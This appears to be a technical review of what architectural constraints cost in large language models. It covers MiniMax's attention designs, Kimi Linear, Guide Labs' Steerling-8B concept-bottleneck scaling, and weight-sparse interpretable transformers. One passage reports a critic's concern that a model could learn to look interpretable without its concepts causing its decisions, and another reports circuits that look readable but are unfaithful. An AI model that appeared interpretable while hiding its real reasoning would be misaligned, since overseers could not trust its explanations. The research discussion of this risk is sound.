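MiniMax discovered its precision problems only after building a large model around a constrained design, and outsiders know of them because the company chose to describe them. Most evidence at this scale comes from published accounts by the teams that built the systems, who usually have few controlled baselines and a product to promote. But these teams work at scales that academic sweeps don't reach. By the 6ND approximation, pretraining MiniMax's M2 took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 60 times as much as the largest run in Shi and colleagues' sweep of sparse attention.

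### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax-Text-01, which MiniMax released before M2, combined Lightning attention with a minority of full-attention layers. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (October 2025) that small hybrids matched full attention on the benchmarks common at the time, including MMLU, BBH and LongBench, a test of questions about long documents. At a larger scale, the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-step reasoning. The team built proxy metrics, tests that need little compute and were meant to track this weakness, and improved the design until the hybrid seemed to match full attention again. Sun didn't trust this result because nobody had checked whether the proxies still tracked real performance at an even larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. MiniMax returned to full attention in all 62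 layers of M2.

This account deserves more trust than a launch announcement because MiniMax admits a flaw in its own earlier models. But MiniMax is also defending M2, and it gives no scores for the hybrids, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the deficit was, at what scale it appeared, or what compute penalty it implies.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* does give numbers, but for a different constraint, sliding-window attention. While developing M2, the team replaced part of the full attention in a model it had already trained with sliding windows, then continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It tried several proportions of window and full attention, both across layers and within them.

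| Test after pretraining | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding the commonest words, 32K tokens | 99 | 99 |
| RULER, finding the commonest words, 128K tokens | 90 | 72 |
| RULER, several lookups, 128K tokens | 99 | 93 |
| Translating into a rare language from a book in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

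The first three rows alone show no gap between the two designs. Both scored close to the maximum on the 32K test, so that test could not distinguish them.

The M2 team then fine-tuned both models on examples of good responses. The hybrid performed about as well as full attention on tasks within 32,000 tokens and clearly worse on longer ones. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, full attention scored 54.7 and the hybrid 50.2. On a simulated telecom help desk, full attention scored 32.5 and the hybrid 21.0, but on a retail version of the same test the hybrid was ahead, 67.5 to 62.3. Some of these differences could be due to chance. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about three points if the models' successes are independent.

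The test used a converted model, and a model that had used sliding windows from the start might have done better. According to Sun, the heads that retrieve distant text form early in pretraining, and continued training can hardly change them. The team could have kept full attention for those heads, but it found it almost impossible to identify all of them. Sun was surprised when OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open model that uses sliding windows, and advised readers to study its long-context performance.

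### MiniMax's move to sparse attention

About seven months after that post, MiniMax changed its attention design again. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) dates the first public diagram of the new design to May 26, 2026. The model that followed, M3, has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that 57 of M3's 60 layers use the new MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA).

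Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe how a layer works:

1. It divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens.
2. A small component, the indexer, scores every earlier token against the current one, and each block takes the score of its best token.
3. The layer keeps 16 blocks, always including the current one.
4. Ordinary attention runs over the tokens in those blocks, at most 2,048 of them.

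Each group of attention heads picks its own blocks. Unlike a sliding window, MSA can reach any part of the text if the indexer finds it.

The indexer is the difficult part to train. It either keeps or drops each block, and this all-or-nothing choice means the next-token loss gives it no usable training signal. Lai and colleagues added a second loss that rewards the indexer for matching where attention goes. In a 10-billion-parameter pilot, training sometimes diverged within a few hundred steps when this second loss could alter the rest of the network. With a weaker setting, training was stable but scores on short tasks slowly declined. Restricting the second loss to the indexer fixed both problems. In the pilot, the indexer also seemed to need to contribute its own output to the layer, but this proved unnecessary once the model used full attention for a short warm-up before the indexer took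 over.

They then trained three versions of a mixture of experts with 109 billion total and 6 billion active parameters, each on 3 trillion tokens, or about 10²³ FLOP. One used full attention throughout. Another switched from full to sparse attention after a warm-up of 40 billion tokens, and the third switched after 2.6 trillion.

| Benchmark | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
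|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 8K tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32K tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The model that was sparse from the start had nearly the same loss curve as the full-attention model. It beat full attention on 24 of the 30 benchmarks that Lai and colleagues scored in points. The model converted to sparse attention won 14, lost 15 and tied one against full attention, roughly the result expected by chance if the two were equally good. After training on another 140 billion tokens of long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128K tokens, against 72.0 for full attention.

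MSA saves compute mainly on long texts. At a million tokens, it cuts the arithmetic in attention 28-fold, and on real hardware the model processes a prompt 14 times as fast and generates text 7.6 times as fast. The published formula implies that the indexer's scoring takes about nine tenths of the remaining arithmetic at that length, and that MSA saves nothing on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens.

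In its launch post for M3, MiniMax says that MSA matched full attention on the "vast majority of capabilities", but it doesn't name the exceptions. Lai and colleagues list closing a remaining gap in long-context retrieval as future work, along with reinforcement learning and use in agents, which carry out long tasks with tools.

### Developers that kept restricted attention

Moonshot AI reached the opposite conclusion from MiniMax in the same month, October 2025. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) introduced a hybrid whose recurrent layers, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), extend Gated DeltaNet (GDN). KDA gives each channel within a head its own forgetting rate, where GDN uses a single rate for the whole head. The hybrid places three KDA layers before each full-attention layer.

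Moonshot chose this ratio in a small test at about 650 million active parameters, with equal compute for every model. The validation text was of a different kind from the training text.

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

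Three and seven KDA layers gave the same training perplexity, so only the unfamiliar text separated them.

The team then ran a scaling ladder, a series of paired training runs at rising compute. According to *Inside Kimi Linear* by Baobao Algorithm Notes, they started near 1 billion active parameters and moved up only if the new design improved on benchmarks. The published sweep covered five sizes, using about 1.5 × 10²⁰ to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The hybrid was more compute-efficient than the full-attention baseline, even though the researchers handicapped the hybrid by tuning the baseline separately at each size and giving the hybrid the same settings.

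The largest paired run compared models with 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP). The recurrent hybrid scored higher on MMLU (73.8 against 71.6) and on an average of long-context tests (54.5 against 52.2). Its accuracy on mathematics also rose faster during reinforcement learning, the stage of training where MiniMax's M1 had trouble. This is the strongest controlled evidence from any large developer in favour of a recurrent hybrid.

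*Kimi Linear* claims in its abstract that the hybrid has a sizeable lead "across all evaluated tasks", but its results show the hybrid behind on several, including LongBench (35.0 against 36.1) and a coding test after fine-tuning (61.0 against 62.6). The long-context lead also depended on removing position signals from the full-attention layers. With those signals in place, the hybrid averaged 51.8, slightly below the baseline. Qiao and colleagues found a similar effect in their much smaller hybrids. Baobao Algorithm Notes adds that some comparison settings were not perfectly fair, and that the team raised the precision of two sets of numbers in the KDA layers partway through the final run, with an uncertain effect on quality.

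Moonshot then scaled up the design in Kimi K3, released in July 2026, which has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, about 35 times as many active parameters as the largest paired test. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. That figure combines the effects of new attention, new connections between layers, a sparser mixture of experts and better data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of KDA. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it keeps the 69 KDA layers and replaces full attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention in the other 24.

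DeepSeek trains its indexer much as MiniMax does, with a full-attention warm-up and a separate loss, but all the heads in a layer share one selection of individual tokens. This design trailed full attention in tests by Shi and colleagues, who have a rival design. Moonshot's choice suggests that a competitor has confidence in DeepSeek's design, but it is not a controlled test.

Alibaba's Qwen team has used both approaches. Lai and colleagues list its 2026 models among the hybrids that replace some attention layers with linear ones. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* describes a newer Qwen method that compresses small groups of earlier tokens before scoring them. This reduces the computation needed for scoring, which makes up most of the arithmetic in MiniMax's method at a million tokens.

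### Why the outcomes differed

MiniMax's first failure could be due to too few full-attention layers. MiniMax-Text-01 used full attention in one of every eight layers, while *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that about one in four was the most common share in 2026. Moonshot's small test also favoured one in four. But the one-in-eight hybrid in that test had a lower validation perplexity than full attention, so if the ratio caused MiniMax's deficit, the deficit was on tasks that perplexity barely reflects. The newest models show that a low share of full attention can work when the other layers can search the whole text.

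| Model | Recurrent layers | Sparse layers | Full-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 (2025) | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Kimi Linear (2025) | 20 | 0 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M3 (2026) | 0 | 57 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 69 | 0 | 24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 69 | 24 | 0 |

The type of recurrent layer may matter as much as the ratio. Lightning attention only lets old entries fade, while KDA, like GDN, can also erase specific ones. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer models to reverse a sequence, recall values by key and track stacks of items. KDA was the most accurate, and Mamba-2, which like Lightning attention can only let old entries fade, failed all three tasks. The study did not include Lightning attention.

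Conversion alone does not explain the sliding-window failure, because MiniMax later converted a full-attention model to MSA with little loss. The important difference is probably that a window cuts a retrieval head off from distant text, while MSA's indexer learns during the warm-up to select the blocks that the head already uses. In the 10-billion-parameter pilot, a sliding window with the same token budget also had higher perplexity than MSA on agent tasks throughout training. Training from scratch does seem to help, given the 24 wins against 14. MiniMax's conversion may also be hard to repeat elsewhere. *Native Position Reindexing for Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a team outside MiniMax that tried to convert Olmo 3 this way and then adopted a different method.

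Training data could also have changed the companies' conclusions, but outsiders can't check this because each company compared designs on its own private mixture of text. Sun warns that an experiment run on last month's mixture might give the opposite result on today's.

Immature software was a reason to avoid restricted attention in 2025, though it affects speed and price more than quality. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* lists two features that the available programs lacked or handled poorly: prefix caching, which reuses work on an opening that many prompts share, and speculative decoding, in which a small module drafts several tokens for the full model to check at once. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, attributes these problems to particular implementations. Developers have since fixed some of them. LMSYS (2026), which develops the serving program SGLang, rebuilt prefix caching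 and memory management for K3, and vLLM did similar work for M3. Software cannot account for the reasoning deficit in MiniMax's first hybrid, but low-precision arithmetic can harm quality directly, as it did in M1's reinforcement learning.

Weak evaluation is the best-supported explanation for why MiniMax adopted a design that it later abandoned. Its hybrid passed the tests in use at the time but fell short on tasks that mattered later. The same could happen with any constraint, including one adopted for safety. Better tests use harder tasks, which, as Sun points out, need far more compute before a difference is statistically significant. Separating two models whose true success rates are 50% and 52% takes about 5,000 tasks per model, even at the loose standard of two standard errors.

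The published evidence for M3 has a similar gap. M2's sliding-window hybrid looked worst on long agent tasks after fine-tuning. Lai and colleagues measured only perplexity on agent tasks, before any fine-tuning, and the three models differed by less than 1%. MiniMax may have run the harder tests privately, but its published comparison could miss a deficit like the one that ended the earlier experiment.

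## Concept modules and the claim of a fixed cost

MiniMax gave no scores for the Lightning hybrids it abandoned, but Guide Labs, which developed the concept module described at the start, has published a full scaling sweep comparing its constrained design with unconstrained baselines. Madsen and colleagues conclude from the sweep that the performance loss from making concepts readable does not grow with scale. Guide Labs also serves its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to users through its product Clarity, so it gains if developers accept that conclusion. The published numbers are detailed enough to check, and they support a weaker claim.

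### How the module splits a prediction

The design descends from concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first score an input on concepts people can name and then predict the answer from those scores. Steerling applies the idea at the end of a transformer. The last layer produces a vector h for each token, which an ordinary model multiplies by its output weights to get a score for every possible token. Steerling first rewrites h as a sum:

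$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

To get k̂, the module gives each of 33,732 labelled concepts an activation between 0 and 1, multiplies a learned vector for each concept by its activation, and adds up the results. It builds û the same way from 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels and form during training. The remainder ε is whatever is left of h. Because the output step is linear, the score for token y splits exactly into three parts:

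$$s_y = w_y\cdot\hat{k} + w_y\cdot\hat{u} + w_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

where w_y holds the output weights for that token, and each dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If "goal" gets a score of 6.0, for instance, labelled concepts such as football might supply 3.5 of it, discovered concepts 1.5 and the remainder 1.0.

The labels come from Atlas, the company's annotation system, which marked over a trillion tokens of training text passage by passage. During training, extra loss terms reward the module for detecting the labelled concepts, keeping the remainder small, and keeping the labelled and discovered parts uncorrelated.

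The remainder largely explains why the design reduces performance so little. Since ε is defined as whatever the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to h. Any vector can be split this way, so with the remainder in place, the module does not limit what the model can compute. The pressure to use concepts comes from extra loss terms, randomly dropping parts of the remainder during training, and sometimes replacing the module's predicted concepts with the true labels.

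Madsen and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the remainder. Its loss was clearly higher from the start, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for a passage, levelled off near 31% instead of 36%. They kept the remainder, partly because they did not know how the gap would change at larger scale. The result is in tension with an earlier company post by Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, which introduced the idea of a "fixed tax". That post's design had no remainder, yet its benchmark curves nearly matched the baseline's at all three sizes tested.

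### The sweep

Steerling-8B is also unusual because it is a diffusion language model. It learns by filling in masked tokens and generates text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of one token at a time. To separate the module's effect from that of diffusion, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. They trained each of these four families at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. The models had 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters, not counting the module.

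The paper describes the sweep as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the listed budgets span a factor of about 50. They run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP for the baselines and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the models with the module, so the highest budget has no baseline.

The fitting had three steps:

1. They found the best achievable loss at each budget with a parabola, as Hoffmann and colleagues did.
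2. They fitted a power law, loss = aC^(−b), through the four lowest points of each family.
3. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to all the runs in a family to estimate the irreducible loss.

The power law in the second step has no term for irreducible loss, so its exponent b describes how total loss falls and is smaller than the γ of earlier sections. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets. Diffusion losses average the error over masked tokens at random masking rates, so they can't be compared with next-token losses.

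| Family | Power-law exponent b | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 (0.058 to 0.062) | 1.857 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with module | 0.070 (0.067 to 0.072) | 1.193 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.053 (0.049 to 0.057) | 2.658 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with module | 0.072 (0.069 to 0.075) | 1.942 (0.14 to 2.47) |

### A fixed shift in the exponent

Madsen and colleagues write in the company's summary of the paper that the interpretable models follow their counterparts with the "same slope and a small constant gap". But in the table, the loss falls faster with the module in both pairs, and the intervals for the two exponents do not overlap.

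According to the paper, the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed offset. But a fixed shift in an exponent means the compute penalty changes with scale. For the next-token pair, the penalty would be proportional to C^(0.060/0.070 − 1), so it would fall by about 28% with every tenfold increase in compute. For the diffusion pair, it would fall by about 46%. If the module doubled the compute needed at 10²⁰ FLOP, the next-token models would break even near 10²² FLOP and the diffusion models a little above 10²¹. Beyond those points, the constrained model would need less compute to train than its baseline. The fitted irreducible losses also imply that models with the module will eventually reach losses that no plain transformer can.

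That is hard to believe, because both families predict the same text and a plain transformer can compute anything it could compute with the module attached. The irreducible losses are also very uncertain. The interval for the plain diffusion family's irreducible loss extends up to 2.84, which is above Steerling-8B's measured loss of 2.72.

Madsen and colleagues do not claim a crossover either. They attribute the steeper slopes to the fixed size of the concept library, which burdens the smallest models most. The following figures come from their parameter counts and their formula for compute per token.

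| Parameters without the module | Module's share of all parameters | Extra compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 89% | 191% |
| 198 million | 38% | 31% |
| 780 million | 18% | 14% |
| 3.2 billion | 7% | 6% |
| 8 billion | 4% | 3% |

The module's extra compute shrinks in relative terms as models grow, as expected for a nearly fixed overhead, but the drop seems too small to explain the whole shift. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the best models for the module's range of budgets would have roughly 0.3 to 1.6 billion parameters, and the extra compute would fall from about 24% to 9%. That would lower the penalty by about 12%, while the fitted exponents imply a fall of about 39% for the next-token pair over the same range. The module may also train badly in narrow models, as the researchers suggest. The learning rate, which was the same for every size and family, is another possible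 cause.

The shrinking overhead makes any other performance penalty hard to detect. Suppose that the pressure to use concepts reduces performance slightly in small models and more in large ones. The total penalty could still fall throughout the sweep, because the overhead shrinks faster than this second penalty grows. A sweep in which the module took the same share of compute at every size would separate the two effects.

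The overhead also shrinks only if the library stays the same size, and Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. By their formula, a million labelled concepts would add about 90% to the compute per token of an 8-billion-parameter model. They could presumably reduce this by compressing the labelled concepts, as they already do for the discovered ones.

### What the 8-billion-parameter forecast tested

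Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the sweep. Madsen and colleagues forecast its loss from the small diffusion models that had the module. The Chinchilla formula gave 2.61 and the power law gave 2.25, both below the actual loss of 2.72.

They present the miss of 0.11 nats as evidence that developers can plan interpretable models with scaling laws. The Chinchilla formula clearly did better than the power law, but 0.11 nats is a lot of compute. With the power-law exponent of 0.072, it corresponds to

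$$\left(\frac{2.72}{2.61}\right)^{1/0.072} \approx 1.8$$

times the compute. The Chinchilla curve is flatter at this scale, so by that curve the same miss is worth roughly three times the compute. A 10% compute penalty would change the loss by only about 0.02 nats, so a forecast with this error cannot show whether the module costs 10% or 80% more compute.

The power law's prediction was off by 0.47 nats, equivalent to about a 14-fold difference in compute. The steep slope therefore did not continue beyond the sweep, which removes most of the support for a crossover.

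The forecast may have missed because the penalty grew. A rise from 1.1 at the top of the sweep to nearly 2 at 8 billion parameters would explain a gap of about this size. Another possible cause is that the large run used a different recipe. Its training text included code, mathematics and machine-rephrased web pages, whereas the sweep used only ordinary web text. Its masking schedule also became much harsher over time, rising from about 20% of tokens to about 80%. That schedule had looked slightly better than uniform masking in a 1.5-billion-parameter test, but in the full run the MMLU score peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. The labelled and discovered concepts also became entangled in the last third of training, which had not been seen in the small tests.

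### The missing baseline

Measuring the penalty directly at this scale requires training a plain diffusion model of the same size on the same text with the same recipe. Guide Labs has not published one. Training it would have taken about as much compute as training Steerling-8B, whose main run used 320 A100 GPUs for three weeks.

Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with open models from other developers. The base models' scores are averages over seven benchmarks, and the instruction-tuned models' scores are averages over six, some of which are not among the seven.

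| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The paper describes its base model as within about 10% of its peers on average, despite using far less compute, and the table supports this. For the five peers with both base and instruction-tuned scores, the gap widens from 10% to 26% after instruction tuning. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, used about twice the compute and scored 10 points higher as a base model and 21 points higher after tuning.

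None of these gaps isolates the module's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their data and recipes, and those differences can easily have a larger effect. A final training stage of 150 billion tokens, with gentler masking and more mathematics and code, raised Steerling-8B's MMLU score from 29.8 to 46.4 and its score on school mathematics from 14.0 to 44.4. Without a matched baseline, the benchmarks are consistent with a penalty of 1.03, which would reflect only the extra arithmetic, or with one of 2 or more. The next-token family, which is closer to the models most developers build, has no run at this scale.

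### Whether the concepts get clearer with scale

The second claim is that interpretability improves as models grow. Madsen and colleagues track four measures, all of which improved with compute in both model families that had the module. Compute alone explained 49% to 75% of the variation between models, while model size and amount of training text, treated separately, explained 62% to 94%. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that larger models detect and separate concepts better, while more text brings the concepts closer to their labels. A developer therefore cannot optimise all four measures with one split of the compute budget.

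The table compares forecasts for Steerling-8B with its measured values.

| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and text | Steerling-8B, base | Steerling-8B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection error (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Entanglement of labelled and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of the output score from concepts | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
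| Match between concepts and their labels, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Guide Labs reports that entanglement was better than predicted, which is true only of the forecast from compute alone. The measured value was two and a half times the 0.62 forecast from size and text, which fits the small models better. Instruction tuning then raised entanglement above both forecasts.

Each measure also leaves out something important:

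- **Detection error** averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any one passage. If a passage had ten labels, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.003, so 0.002 says little by itself. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) gives a more informative figure: the model has a 96.2% chance of scoring a passage that contains a concept above one that doesn't. The labels themselves come from another model, so this is agreement between two models.
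- **Entanglement** captures only linear correlation, so the two sets of concepts could share information in other ways. It is also sensitive to the final settings of training, which changed it by a factor of 3 to 10 in the small models.
- **The share from concepts** counts discovered concepts as well as labelled ones, so a high share does not mean that people can read the prediction. It also adds absolute values. If labelled concepts contribute +5 to a score, discovered concepts −5 and the remainder +1, the measure gives 91%, though the net score comes entirely from the remainder.
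- **The match with labels** is a language model's rating of whether the words a concept promotes fit its name. It does not test whether the concept is active in the right places.

The fits cannot determine where the improvement ends. Several put the final value at the measure's best possible score, which Madsen and colleagues take to mean that the small models' data had not yet begun to level off.

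Madsen and colleagues ran a more practical test of whether people can control the model through its concepts. They added a concept's vector to the model's internal state and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. In a late checkpoint, adding the vector expressed the target concept more strongly than naming it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91) but produced worse writing (0.97 against 1.59). The combined score was 1.02 for the vector and 1.16 for the prompt. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed them. The last training stage, which included practice at responding to added vectors, raised the vector's combined score to 1.15, about what prompting had scored before that stage.

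### Outside tests and criticism

No outside group seems to have published a replication of the scaling sweep. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent test. It is not entirely independent, since Guide Labs thanks Barbiero for feedback on its paper, and Barbiero's group proposes a rival design.

One experiment compared five small language models trained on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. A strict bottleneck, which had to predict every token from labelled concepts alone, had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model, a loss gap of over 2.3 nats. Adding a remainder closed most of the gap, both in a Steerling-like model and in the rival design, which had the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable models. The strict bottleneck had no discovered concepts, so it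 was much more constrained than Steerling without its remainder would be. Even so, the size of the difference suggests that the cost of concept modules depends mainly on how much of the prediction can bypass the labelled concepts. All the models were of similar size, so the experiment does not show how that cost scales.

Barbiero and colleagues also measured how much each model's predictions changed when they altered a concept, and the Steerling-like model's changed least. The comparison is not entirely even, because they altered the other models' concept activations directly but had to inject concept vectors into Steerling's earlier layers. However, the Steerling-like model responded most sharply when they steered whole groups of concepts on or off.

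In Steerling-8B, the part of the output that passes through labelled concepts depends almost entirely on about 500 of them. This calculation left out the discovered concepts, so it does not show how much of the full model's output depends on labelled ones. Cutting the number to 16, few enough for a person to inspect, made the model's predictions worse. That again suggests that the performance loss grows as the constraint becomes strict enough to be useful.

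A critic on the forum LessWrong, in a post with the same title as the company's announcement, *Steerling-8B*, objected to any training on concept labels because the model could learn to look interpretable without the concepts causing its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this objection, since removing a concept's contribution does change the output score by that amount. But it does not guarantee that a concept called "football" carries only information about football. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, known as concept leakage, and sometimes replace predicted concepts with true labels during training, partly for this reason.

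The module also explains only the last step of the computation. It can show that a topic or tone favoured a particular word, but the 32 layers that produced the final vector remain as hard to read as in any other transformer. Weight-sparse models are meant to make those layers readable.

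## Sparse weights, confined knowledge and readable reasoning

In a weight-sparse transformer, almost every weight is zero, so each neuron connects to only a few entries in a token's vector. Neurons in dense transformers are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A neuron with only a few connections can help represent fewer concepts.

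### Setting nearly every weight to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, down to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

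They tested the models on 20 simple tasks that each require choosing between two possible next tokens. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons and connections that could do the task while everything else in the network stayed frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

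Some circuits are small enough to read in full. The circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The earliest feed-forward layer turns the opening mark into two signals, one for its presence and one for its type. A later attention head uses the presence signal to find the mark and copies the type signal to the end of the text. Another circuit decides how to close a list by averaging a bracket signal over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average. Long lists did fool the model, and they also fooled ordinary dense models of similar ability.

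Making a model sparser at a fixed total size gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Adding total weights while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and a lower loss, perhaps because a larger model has more places to put its nonzero weights. Sparsity seems to hurt performance less as models grow, if compute is left out of the comparison. On current hardware, larger matrices need more arithmetic even when all the added entries are zero.

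### Why the compute penalty is so large

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense models with comparable capability, to train and to run. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute that Gundlach and colleagues cite, sparse models would reach a given capability about three to five years after dense ones.

Much of the penalty comes from hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units reach about 989 trillion operations per second, while the general-purpose units that can pick out scattered numbers reach about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose units were faster only when less than about 1% of the weights were nonzero. Nvidia's built-in support for sparse matrices requires two zeros in every group of four numbers and at most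 doubles the speed.

Training is also hard to make efficient because the method calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which ones to keep. That calculation is about a third of the arithmetic in ordinary training, so skipping the zeros everywhere else would speed up training at most threefold. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, and the models trained noticeably worse when the researchers discarded most of those averages.

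Gao and colleagues consider many of these problems tractable, but they argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not match the efficiency of dense models, because it would need extra wiring to route each weight separately. They call their models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas MiniMax's M2 uses 9.8 billion parameters per token. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe both the overhead and the size limit as still unsolved.

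The researchers measured the cost and the benefit on the same small models, most of which had eight layers. The range of 100 to 1,000 does not show a trend, because they did not report how the penalty changes with size.

### Whether a small circuit shows what the model does

Small circuits are useful only if they reflect how the full model works. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and found smaller circuits than in a dense model on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. The circuits looked readable, but the search could also find circuits for a nonsensical task. About 30 nodes were enough to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task of predicting "he" or "she".

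Drori also searched for circuits that complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits always failed when both had the same gender, presumably because they picked the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on those sentences, so an auditor who relied on the circuit would have misjudged the model. Drori attributes these failures to the search method, not weight-sparse training. Still, the 16-fold figure comes from a similar search, and it is uncertain whether a stricter one would confirm it.

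Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than circuits. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A weight counted as interpretable only if its rule also worked on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Most of the rules concern a single token or its neighbours, and they describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. The study did not match the sparse and dense models for loss, so part of the gap could reflect weaker models doing simpler things.

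Another way around the compute penalty is to leave the deployed model dense. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a finished model and approximates a weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. Each unit between the two reads from a few numbers and writes to a few others, and researchers can remove units one at a time to find circuits. The method reached the same accuracy as rival methods with less than 1% of the data they needed. It worked on Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, but only for one matrix at a time. Yan and colleagues replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small, and they had to retune the nonzero values to keep errors from accumulating. This approach doesn't reduce capability, because users still get the original model, but every conclusion depends on how closely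 the sparse copy matches that model.

### Sparse neurons and the features they can hide

A milder constraint limits how many neurons are active at once without restricting the weights. An early version is the most instructive case in this area because its performance penalty almost disappeared, along with much of its safety benefit.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, the step that decides how strongly each feed-forward neuron responds. Their version, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share of the whole layer:

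$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

If one neuron has an input of 4 and three others have 0, the first keeps nearly all its value. If all four have an input of 1, each falls to a quarter. The function therefore favours concepts that occupy one neuron and suppresses those spread over many.

On its own, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Matching an ordinary model would therefore take about 1.4 to 2 times the parameters, and the same multiple of compute if both train on the same text. The performance loss grew with model size.

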